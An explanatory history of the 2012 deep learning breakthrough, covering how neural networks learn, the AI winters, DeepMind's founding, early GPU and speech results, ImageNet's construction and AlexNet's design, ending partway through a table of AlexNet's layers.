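# The deep learning breakthrough of 2012, the change in expectations about AI, and the founding of OpenAI

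## AI research and its expectations before 2012

Deep learning builds AI programs from many layers of simple numerical units, and the program learns the units' settings from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. In the autumn of 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto used it to win the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Most computer vision researchers soon changed their methods, and technology companies competed to hire deep learning specialists. In December 2015, some of those specialists and a few Silicon Valley investors and founders set up OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory where they hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.

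In the 2000s, most AI researchers regarded neural networks, the programs that deep learning trains, as an old idea that had not worked out. Few of them talked about human-level AI as something they might build in their lifetimes. Some of their reasons for these views were good.

### How a neural network computes and learns

Every unit in a neural network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. According to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's (2015) review of deep learning in *Nature*, the most popular such function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), f(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Older networks used smoother curves such as 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Without a nonlinear function, a network of fifty layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not, because a weighted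 sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

The units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last gives the answer, such as a score for each category. The units in between are called hidden units, and their outputs are the network's intermediate description of the data.

The most common way to train such a network is supervised learning, in which people collect examples and pair each with the correct answer. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the answer, and calculates how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. The list of these numbers is called the gradient. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Practitioners usually average the gradient over a small batch of examples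 before each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent, and repeat with new batches until the error stops falling. Then they test the network on examples that were not used in training.

The gradient is hardest to compute for weights deep inside the network, which affect the output only through other units. Backpropagation computes it with the chain rule of calculus, working from the output back towards the input. For example, suppose a very small network has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output unit, and the training example has inputs 1 and 2 and a correct output of 1. The hidden unit's weights are 0.2 and 0.4, so its sum is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The output unit multiplies this by its own weight, 0.6, and for simplicity applies no nonlinearity, so the network's output is 0.6. If the error is half the squared difference between this and the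 correct output, it is 0.5 × (0.6 − 1)² = 0.08.

Now the backward pass. The derivative of the error with respect to the output is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the minus sign means that a higher output would reduce the error. The output weight acted on a hidden value of 1, so its gradient is −0.4 × 1 = −0.4. The hidden value reached the output through a weight of 0.6, so the derivative with respect to the hidden value is −0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24. The ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive sums and changes nothing here. Multiplying −0.24 by each of the two inputs gives the gradients of the first two weights. Each weight then moves against its gradient, in this case by a tenth of it:

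| Weight | Before | Gradient | After one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First input to hidden unit | 0.2 | −0.24 | 0.224 |
| Second input to hidden unit | 0.4 | −0.48 | 0.448 |
| Hidden unit to output | 0.6 | −0.40 | 0.640 |

With the new weights, the hidden value is 1.12, the output is about 0.717, and the error is about 0.040, half of what it was. A large network learns in the same way but has far more weights. LeCun and colleagues wrote that a typical system in 2015 had hundreds of millions. Backpropagation makes training at that size possible because one backward pass computes the gradient for every weight, whereas nudging the weights one at a time would take a separate run of the network for each.

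### Why most researchers used something else

A typical image or speech system of the 2000s learned much less than this. People first designed features by hand, such as the number of edges at each orientation in each patch of a photograph, and wrote a program to extract them. A simple classifier then learned from examples how to weight the features. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, computes one weighted sum of the features and assigns the image to a category if the sum passes a threshold.

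Such a classifier can only divide its inputs with a flat boundary, so nearly all the difficulty lies in designing the features. LeCun and colleagues illustrate this with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks much like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have almost no pixels in common, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same snow may match closely. Good features must be insensitive to pose and background but sensitive to the small differences between dog and wolf. Specialists spent years designing features separately for images and for speech, and little of the work carried over from one to the other.

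The approach still had attractions. The favourite classifier of the period, the support vector machine, looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two categories, and its training problem has a single best solution that a computer can reliably find. Neural networks had no such guarantee. Researchers commonly believed that gradient descent would get stuck in a poor local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves although much better settings exist elsewhere. They also thought it infeasible for a network to learn several layers of useful features with little built-in knowledge. Practical experience did not make neural networks more appealing. Even *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), which recommended them for reading documents, described a "confusing plethora" of methods. Its most important advice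 was to get as large a training set as possible, but few people had a large one. Fei-Fei Li, who led the building of the ImageNet dataset, later recalled that before it everyone in AI was working "with a tiny bit of data".

Statisticians were at first indifferent to neural networks because they saw them as one more nonlinear model, not very different from those they already had, according to a textbook passage quoted in Cook (2016), *the big deal about neural networks*. By the mid-1990s newer methods had displaced neural networks. A graduate student who took Princeton's AI course in the autumn of 2008 came away thinking that they were a backwater, as he recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. In a 2018 reply to a reader of his essay *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote, "We all had decided that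 back propagation was a dead end. We were wrong."

Researchers were quite wrong to worry that neural networks would get stuck in poor local minima. Large networks nearly always reach solutions of similar quality wherever they start, and by 2015 LeCun and colleagues could cite both theory and experiments for this. But the practical judgement that neural networks did not beat the alternatives was mostly fair for its time. The historian of computing Hansen Hsu (2025) says in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that neural networks could not consistently beat other methods until much larger datasets and much more computing power became available, and both came from outside AI research. Someone choosing a method in 2005 for a few thousand images and an ordinary processor had no obvious reason to choose a deep network.

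### Earlier booms and the caution they left behind

AI research was ambitious from the start. In 1950, Alan Turing thought that by 2000 a computer might converse well enough to pass for a person much of the time, and he estimated that the programming would take sixty people fifty years. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It also described the main obstacle as writing the programs rather than the capacity of machines, which is nearly the opposite of what the Toronto group found in 2012.

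Neural networks had their first boom soon after Dartmouth. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, presented the perceptron, a machine for recognising images such as letters. Public excitement followed and government funding rose sharply, according to Wikipedia's article *Neural network (machine learning)*. But the perceptron had only one layer of adjustable weights, which made it a linear classifier, able to separate categories only with flat boundaries, and nobody had a good way to train more layers. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limits mathematically in 1969. Hsu writes that AI researchers had largely rejected the approach by the early 1970s.

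By then, disappointment was spreading to the rest of AI. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the field had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain cut most of its university funding for AI. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, reduced its open-ended AI grants around the same time.

The next boom came from expert systems, the commercial form of a rival, logic-inspired approach to AI. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) contrasts this approach, in which people write down symbols and rules of inference, with a brain-inspired one, in which a system learns its representations from data. To build an expert system, a programmer would interview a specialist and turn the answers into hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. The computer maker Digital Equipment used an expert system called XCON to work out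 which components a customer's order needed, and many companies copied the idea in the 1980s. The rules turned out to be expensive to maintain, and the systems failed badly on cases the rule writers had not foreseen. The market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and DARPA cut its AI spending again. People in the field call these slumps "AI winters".

After two AI winters, researchers had an obvious motive to promise less. They described their work as computer vision, planning or speech recognition, and published in those fields' specialised journals. It is hard to say how much they did this to protect their funding and how much because they believed general intelligence was remote. Brooks, who had been in the field since the 1970s, argues for the second explanation. He says general intelligence was always what AI researchers ultimately wanted, and they worked on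 small problems because those were the ones on which they could make progress.

Few researchers used the term AGI. An AGI conference began in 2008, with about 20 papers a year, and a journal followed in 2009. Brooks counted 47 papers in the journal's first ten years, compared with 2,080 articles since 1987 in just one of the half-dozen main computer vision journals. He chose this comparison to deflate what he saw as hype, but AGI research was clearly a much smaller field.

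### The researchers who kept working on neural networks

Geoffrey Hinton began his career in the 1970s, when neural networks were already out of favour, and moved between four institutions in ten years looking for somewhere to study them. In 1986, with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, he published the work that made backpropagation widely known. Several groups had already discovered the method independently. The work revived interest in neural networks under the name "connectionism", mainly among cognitive scientists in San Diego rather than AI researchers. Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987.

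Yann LeCun spent a year there with him before joining Bell Labs in 1988. LeCun specialised in convolutional networks, in which each unit looks at only a small patch of the image and all the units in a group share the same weights. The effect is like sliding one small filter over the whole picture. Sharing weights greatly reduces their number, and it lets the network detect a shape in one corner after learning to detect it in another. Banks had begun using LeCun's system to read cheques by the mid-1990s, and at one point it read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. His 1998 network for reading documents had seven layers and 60,000 weights. But when he and others tried larger and more complicated images, the results were poor, and Understanding AI dates neural networks' second fall from fashion to that failure.

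Yoshua Bengio, in Montreal, worked on neural networks for language, among other things. Canadian funding brought the three together. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme on neural computation, which Bengio and LeCun both joined. Hinton directed it until 2013, according to CIFAR's profile *Geoffrey Hinton*.

Around 2006, members of this circle found a way to train deep networks, which were widely believed to be too hard to train. They trained one layer at a time, without labels. The first layer learned to represent the input well enough to reconstruct it, the second learned to reconstruct the activity of the first, and so on. They then added an output layer and adjusted the whole network with backpropagation, starting from the weights already learned. This "pre-training" worked well for recognising handwritten digits and detecting pedestrians, especially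 where labelled examples were scarce. Later work showed that it was unnecessary with enough labelled data. Bengio and colleagues still credit it with overcoming the belief that deep networks were too hard to train, so its effect on opinion may have outlasted its technical use.

Jürgen Schmidhuber ran another group in Lugano, Switzerland. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter had published the long short-term memory network, which reads a sequence step by step and can retain information over long stretches. Schmidhuber has long objected to histories that centre on Toronto, Montreal and LeCun. The *Nature* review stated that mainstream researchers had largely forsaken convolutional networks until 2012. Schmidhuber called this misleading in his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* and pointed to a contest his laboratory had won with such networks in 2011. His objection has some force,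 since LeCun, Bengio and Hinton were telling a story in which they had been right all along. But according to Hsu, almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before 2012, which supports the review's description of most researchers in that field.

### DeepMind

Researchers who still believed in neural networks did not necessarily expect human-level AI soon. The people who did expect it reached that view by a different route, although both groups had ties to Lugano. Shane Legg, a New Zealander, took his doctorate there with a thesis on AIXI, a theoretical model of perfect intelligence. He defended it in June 2008 with Schmidhuber as co-adviser, according to the announcement of USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). AIXI is an imaginary agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more credence to simpler ones, and picks the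 actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it defined the goal in a way that let researchers study general intelligence mathematically.

Legg then went to University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, which Hinton had set up a decade earlier, and met Demis Hassabis there in 2009. Hassabis had been a chess master at thirteen, helped make the video game *Theme Park*, run a games studio and then taken a doctorate in neuroscience. In 2010 Legg and Hassabis founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman, whom Hassabis had known since their teens. Its stated mission was to solve intelligence by developing AGI and then apply it to humanity's other problems.

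Talking publicly about AGI still took some nerve. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis introducing a talk in San Francisco in August 2010 on different approaches to building AGI, and hesitating before he said the term. DeepMind's founders also adjusted their message to the listener, according to the account of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis in Infobae's *Del ajedrez a la revolución de la I.A* (2026). They could present grand ambitions to Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal. His firm Founders Fund invested $1.85 million for a quarter of the company, a sum that Observer's *Google DeepMind's 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) calls modest. Four years later Google bought the whole company for about $650 million.

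When Legg interviewed applicants, he tested them by bringing up how soon AGI might arrive and what dangers it might carry, then watching their reaction, because, as he told TIME in 2023, "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". Since 2011 he had publicly given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He said Hinton and Bengio both thought he was "pretty crazy" for it. Legg was recalling other people's opinions twelve years later, after both men had changed their minds, so his account deserves a little caution, but it fits with how seldom anyone in their circle wrote about AGI at the time. Legg (2011) told readers of the forum LessWrong that the sign of progress to look for was a machine that could learn to play a really wide range of games from raw perception, and DeepMind soon set about building one.

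Sam Altman, who later ran the startup investor Y Combinator and co-founded OpenAI, first encountered AI research as a Stanford undergraduate between 2003 and 2005. Banks had already been using neural networks to read cheques for years, and in October 2005 a driverless car from Stanford won a DARPA race across the Mojave Desert. Yet in 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said that he had worked in the university's AI lab and had always thought the subject "the coolest thing", but that "nothing was working at the time".

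## The first large results with deep networks, 2009 to mid-2012

Neural networks began to beat other methods around 2009, first at recognizing speech and then at classifying small images. Most of the learning methods were old. The main change was that researchers now trained the networks on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that Nvidia and its competitors made for video games.

### Training on graphics processors

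An ordinary processor does most of its calculations one after another. A GPU has hundreds of small execution units that work at the same time, each drawing a different part of the screen. This suits neural networks because the units in a layer of the network do not depend on one another, so a program can compute all their weighted sums at once, and likewise their gradients on the backward pass. Until 2007, anyone using a GPU for something other than graphics had to rewrite the problem as a series of drawing operations. A few groups did this for neural networks, with modest gains in speed. Nvidia's CUDA platform then let programmers write fairly normal programs instead.

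In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues at Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano found that their graphics card ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as the computer's main processor. Their largest network had 12 million weights and took 114.5 hours to train, or just under five days. At the main processor's speed, training would have taken about six months.

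Cireşan and colleagues used this speed to test whether deep networks just needed more training. Many researchers had concluded that deep networks needed pre-training before backpropagation would work, because gradients can shrink as they move back through the layers. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient at each layer by the slope of the units' nonlinear function. The older function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), never has a slope above 1/4, so ten layers can shrink a gradient by a factor of about a million unless large weights compensate.

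The test was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Before each pass through the training images, the program slightly rotated, stretched and bent them, so the network almost never got exactly the same image twice. The best network, trained with plain backpropagation and no pre-training, misread 35 of the test digits, or 0.35%. The previous record, 0.39%, was only four digits worse, but it had required a more complicated method. The paper suggested that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

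### Speech recognition

A speech recogniser of the time had several components. A hidden Markov model represented the order of sounds. It divided each speech sound, or phone, into a few successive states and stored the probability of moving from one state to the next. An acoustic model scored how well each frame, a slice of the recording about 25 milliseconds long, fitted each state. A language model gave higher scores to likely sequences of words, and a search program looked for the sentence with the best total score.

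The acoustic model was usually a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the sounds typical of a state as a sum of bell-shaped curves. Researchers replaced this one component with a deep network and left the rest of the recogniser nearly unchanged. The network took in several neighbouring frames, often 11, and gave a probability for every state at the middle frame. But the hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule converts one to the other:

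p(sound | state) = p(state | sound) × p(sound) / p(state)

The term p(sound) is the same for all states, so it does not affect which one scores best, and the program only has to divide each of the network's outputs by how common that state is. Suppose the network gives 0.6 to silence and 0.3 to the start of an "s". If silence makes up 30% of all frames and the start of an "s" only 1%, the scores are 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 and 0.3 / 0.01 = 30, so the "s" fits the sound much better.

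The network also needed a correct state for every training frame. There were millions of frames, too many to label by hand, so the old recogniser produced the labels by matching each recording to its known transcript.

Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton tried the method in Toronto in 2009, in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*. They trained on 462 speakers from TIMIT, a small standard collection of recorded sentences, and tested on 24. Their best network had a phone error rate of 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method. The network had four pre-trained layers of 2,048 units and a smaller fifth layer, and one pass of backpropagation through the data took about 13 minutes on a GPU.

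This was a small gain on a small test, and *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) later called it only slightly better than the best single system of the time. Microsoft's researchers persisted partly because the two systems made very different mistakes, which suggested that the network had strengths the older system lacked. Hinton was more impressed. According to Understanding AI, he told a thousand researchers at a conference that year to buy Nvidia cards, then emailed the company to ask for a free one, but it refused.

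The large gain came two years later at Microsoft. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) tested a deep network on Switchboard, a benchmark of recorded phone calls. The word error rate, roughly the share of words that the recogniser gets wrong, fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. This cut errors by about a third in a field where researchers had been tuning Gaussian mixtures for decades.

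Groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM then reviewed their results together in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), which breaks down the gain on Switchboard. A network with one hidden layer and no neighbouring frames had an error rate of 29.4%, worse than the Gaussian mixtures. Adding five frames on each side reduced it to 25.7%. Using seven hidden layers with the same total number of weights, about 45 million, reduced it to 19.6%, so most of the improvement came from depth rather than size. More accurate labels and some pruning of weights reduced it by about one more percentage point. The final network, trained on 309 hours of speech, did as well as a Gaussian system trained on 2,000 hours.

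The review compares old and new acoustic models on five large tasks:

| Task | Hours of speech used to train the network | Error with Gaussian mixtures | Error with deep network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switchboard phone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% (with much more data) | 12.3% |
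| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

The networks made fewer errors in every comparison, but the reduction ranged from 7% for broadcast news to 33% for Switchboard, with no clear relation to the amount of training speech. The reviewers were assessing their own method, but three of the groups worked for companies that already had highly tuned recognisers, and they had little reason to compare the networks with weak ones. By 2013, the reduction on Switchboard had grown to over 40%, according to *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Seide, 2013).

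Little of the Switchboard gain came from pre-training, which lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point. Deng and colleagues explain that, with plenty of labelled speech, pre-training mainly gave the initial weights roughly the right scale, and researchers could do this more simply by choosing the random starting values carefully.

### The contest wins in Lugano and the dispute over priority

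Meanwhile Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Lugano had moved on to convolutional networks. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) described a GPU program that trained large convolutional networks in days instead of months. The networks used max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small square of a filter's output, so that shifting the image slightly has little effect on the result. The group got its best results by training several networks, often on differently processed versions of the images, and averaging their outputs.

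In 2011 the group won contests in recognising handwriting and traffic signs. The traffic-sign data had 43 kinds of sign, with 26,640 images for training and 12,569 for testing. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reports that 25 networks together misread 0.54% of the test images, while people made twice as many errors and the next best program three times as many. Training took 37 hours on four GPUs.

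Schmidhuber's own history of the field, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), calls this the first superhuman visual pattern recognition in a controlled competition. He credits other groups with running neural networks on GPUs before his did, as early as 2004, so his claim to priority over the Toronto group rests mainly on his group's results.

Hsu credits the Lugano network with four contest wins and calls them a milestone, but gives the usual reply that the datasets were smaller and the results did not change the field of computer vision. The point about size is clearly right for traffic signs, since the ImageNet challenge had more than a million photographs. It is less convincing for handwriting. Cireşan and colleagues also trained on about 939,000 images of 3,755 Chinese characters, nearly four times as many categories as in the ImageNet challenge, and reduced the error rate from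 10.0% to 6.5%. They estimated that this training would have taken more than a year without a GPU.

Vision researchers could easily discount results of this kind for a different reason: the images were simple. The Chinese characters were single symbols centred in a square of 48 by 48 pixels, and the traffic signs were closely cropped. Neural networks had been reading handwriting on cheques since the 1990s. Most of the field worked on photographs of ordinary objects, with clutter and changing viewpoints, and the Lugano group had less evidence on those. Its best result was on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories and images only 32 pixels wide, where its error rate was 11.2%, down from 18.5%. Schmidhuber has a good case that his laboratory was the first to win with convolutional networks and GPUs together, but the wins did not persuade most vision researchers to change their methods.

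### Google's cat experiment

In June 2012, researchers from Google and Stanford presented a much larger network that learned without labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a network could learn to detect something like a face without being told which images contained one. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, at 200 by 200 pixels, and trained a nine-layer network with a billion weights. Other large networks of the time had around 10 million weights.

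The network was an autoencoder. As in the pre-training of 2006, each stage learned features from which it could reconstruct its own input. Training minimised the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the total activity of the features. The penalty led the network to encode each image with a few strongly active units, and such units tend to represent patterns that recur across many images.

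Google trained the network on 1,000 machines with 16,000 ordinary processor cores for three days. Each copy of the network was too big for a single machine, so the software split it across 169. Five copies trained on different parts of the data. Each fetched the latest weights from central servers and sent back its gradients without waiting for the others. Some gradients were therefore slightly out of date, but this did little harm to training.

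After training the network without labels, the researchers used labelled test images to search for units that responded to particular things. One unit responded strongly to cat faces. Used as a detector on about 28,000 images, it was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no cat". This result is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best unit and cut-off using the same test images. The best unit for human faces was right 81.7% of the time. When the researchers removed images with detectable faces from the training data and trained again, the accuracy of the best face unit fell to 72.5%, which is good evidence that the network had learned about faces from the videos.

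The experiment showed that a network could learn to pick out a category without labels, but it did not produce a good cat detector. The paper cautiously compared the network to babies, who might in principle learn to group faces just by seeing many of them. It also noted that the human visual cortex has about a million times as many neurons and synapses as the network.

A second test gave a better idea of what would work next. The team added an output layer and trained the whole network on labelled ImageNet photographs in about 22,000 categories. The network chose the right category 15.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system. But the same network reached 13.6% when it started from random weights and learned only from the labelled photographs, so about two-thirds of the improvement did not depend on unsupervised learning. The unsupervised stage mattered more on an older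 version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, where accuracy was 19.2% with it and 16.1% without it. The earlier record was 16.7%.

Supervised learning became the main approach to image recognition over the next few years, for much the same reason that pre-training declined in speech recognition. An autoencoder learns whatever helps it rebuild an image, including backgrounds and textures that may be useless for telling one object from another. Labels train a network directly to tell objects apart, and ImageNet now supplied millions of them. Google's network also needed a lot of computation for what it did. It had a billion weights, partly because it did not share them across the image as a convolutional network does. The network that won the ImageNet challenge that autumn was trained entirely on labelled photographs, using two GPUs in a student's bedroom.

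## The ImageNet result of 2012 and how AlexNet worked

The network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012 is now called AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, the student who programmed it. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a convolutional network with 60 million weights that learned to sort photographs by training on 1.2 million labelled examples. The examples came from a separate project run by computer vision researchers who were hardly thinking about neural networks.

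### How Fei-Fei Li's group built ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet after she joined Princeton in January 2007. As a doctoral student she had collected about 9,000 images in 101 categories, and she had noticed that vision algorithms did better with larger and more varied data. She also knew of an estimate that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object, and wanted a dataset on that scale. Colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the day could use so many images. According to Understanding AI, a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far".

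The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy, in which a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog. For each category, Li's group entered the synonyms into several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a thousand images, so the group also searched for variants such as "whippet dog" and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This yielded about 10,000 candidates per category, most of them wrong. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, reported that on average 26% of the candidates for a mammal category were correct. The figure was 80% for bottlenose dolphins and 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

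So people had to look at every image. Li worked out how long this would take for 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidates each, if three people checked each image at two images per second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years

In the summer of 2008 the group found Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay, and hired more than 25,000 workers there. ImageNet had no images in July 2008, 3 million in December and 11 million by April 2010.

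The workers read a definition and clicked on the images that fitted it. Some were careless, so the group needed more than one vote per image, and harder categories needed more votes than easy ones. The group first had at least ten people vote on a sample of images from each category, and used these votes to estimate the chance that an image belonged in the category, given any combination of yes and no votes. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) report that two yes votes and no objections meant a 97% chance that an image showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. The group then collected votes on each remaining image until the estimate was high enough. Independent checkers went through 80 categories and found 99.7% of the images correct.

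ImageNet got little attention at first. In 2009, the main computer vision conference accepted the paper describing it only as a poster. Li started a contest based on the dataset partly to get people to use it.

### The contest and the runner-up

The contest used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories, chosen so that none contained another. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists 1,281,167 training images for 2012, with between 732 and 1,300 per category. Entrants also got 50,000 labelled validation images for checking their progress, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with breeds of dog, which brought the number of breeds to 120, so the entrants' programs had to distinguish some breeds that most people cannot tell apart.

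A program could make five guesses for each test image, and the image counted as an error only if all five were wrong. This top-5 error is more forgiving than the top-1 error, which counts only the first guess. It was used because each photograph had a single label but might show several things, and a program that labeled the table rather than the bowl on it had not really made a mistake. Five random guesses would all be wrong 99.5% of the time. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and about 26% in 2011, and Li had begun to wonder whether the dataset was too difficult for most algorithms.

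The runner-up in 2012, from the University of Tokyo, was a good example of the hand-engineered approach near its best. Gunji, Higuchi and colleagues (2012) described the method at the contest's workshop in *Scalable Multiclass Object Categorization with Fisher Based Features*. Their program examined small patches of each photograph at every sixth pixel and at five sizes. It computed four standard descriptions of each patch, which people had designed over the years to capture edge directions, colour, texture and coarse layout. It then reduced each description to 64 numbers.

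A photograph has thousands of patches, but a classifier needs a single list of numbers of fixed length. The Tokyo group used a Fisher vector as this list. They fitted a mixture of 256 bell-shaped curves to the patch descriptors, much as speech researchers did with sounds, to represent what patches usually look like. For each new photograph, the program calculated how the centre and width of each curve would have to change to fit its patches better. Doing this for the whole picture, its four quarters and three strips gave 64 × 2 × 256 × 8 = 262,144 numbers for each type of descriptor. A linear classifier for each type scored the 1,000 categories, and a weighted sum of the scores gave the answer. The whole process took about two weeks on 124 processor cores.

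A linear classifier with 262,144 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 262 million weights, so the runner-up's four classifiers together had about a billion, about 17 times as many as AlexNet. Nearly all of the runner-up's learned weights were in this last step, and they could only combine features that people had already chosen.

Oxford, with 27.0%, and a team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA, with 27.1%, finished just behind Tokyo's 26.2% in the results published by ImageNet (2012). Both also used Fisher vectors. Three strong groups had independently tuned the same kind of system to within a percentage point of one another, which suggests that it had little room left to improve.

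### How the Toronto project started

Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's graduate students in Toronto and later a co-founder of OpenAI, had the idea of entering a neural network in the ImageNet competition. He believed that neural networks would keep improving as they got more data, and ImageNet was a way to test this. In 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky, a fellow student who was unusually good at making code run fast on GPUs, to train a convolutional network on ImageNet. Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, supervised the work.

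AlexNet developed gradually, although people often describe it as a sudden invention, according to the history that Hsu published in March 2025, when the Computer History Museum and Google released the original source code. Krizhevsky had already written a GPU program called cuda-convnet for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel-wide images that the Lugano group also used. He extended it to run on several GPUs, then spent about a year adjusting the network's settings and retraining it until it beat the competition. The code has had many versions, and many of the programs that circulate online as AlexNet are later recreations based on the paper. According to Understanding AI, the design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, except that it had about a thousand times as many weights.

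### From a photograph to 1,000 probabilities

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. The input is a patch of a photograph, 224 pixels square. Each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so the input consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The program subtracts the training set average from these values, but it does not extract edges or textures in advance.

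The first layer slides 96 small filters over the patch. Each filter covers a square of 11 by 11 pixels and moves four pixels at a time. At position (x, y) it computes

z(x, y) = b + Σ w(i, j, c) × a(4x + i, 4y + j, c)

where a is the value of colour c at a pixel, w is the filter's weight for that colour and place, and the sum runs over 11 rows, 11 columns and 3 colours. The constant b, called a bias, is also learned. This operation is the convolution that gives the network its name. Suppose a filter has positive weights on its left half and negative ones on its right half. Over an even patch of sky the two halves cancel, but where a bright area meets a dark one to its right, the sum is large. The filter detects vertical edges, and its output is a map of where they are. Nobody gave AlexNet such a filter. All of the weights started as small random numbers, and after training most of the 96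 filters detected edges and stripes at various angles or blobs of colour.

Every sum then goes through the ReLU, f(z) = max(0, z). The older tanh function flattens out at both ends, where learning nearly stops. In a test by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017, a reprint of their earlier paper), a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error on CIFAR-10 six times as fast as one with tanh units. They ranked the ReLU first among the unusual features of their design because they could not have experimented with networks of this size without it.

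AlexNet applies max-pooling after its first, second and fifth layers, keeping only the strongest response in each small square of a map. The squares are three units wide and their centres are two units apart, so neighbouring squares overlap by one unit. Pooling shrinks the maps from 55 units wide to 27, then 13, then 6. In the first two layers, a normalisation step before pooling reduces a unit's output when neighbouring filters respond strongly at the same place.

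The later convolutional layers work like the first, except that their filters read the maps from the layer before instead of the three colours. A second-layer filter can therefore respond to a combination of edges, such as a corner, and filters in later layers to larger and more complicated patterns. The weights of each layer, leaving out the biases, follow from its dimensions:

| Layer | Filters or units | Output before pooling | Weights |
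| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional 1 | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 34,848 |
| Convolutional 2 | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,200 |
| Convolutional 3 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 884,736 |
| Convolutional 4 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 663,552 |
| Convolutional 5 | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,368 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 37,748,736 |
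| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 4,096,000 |

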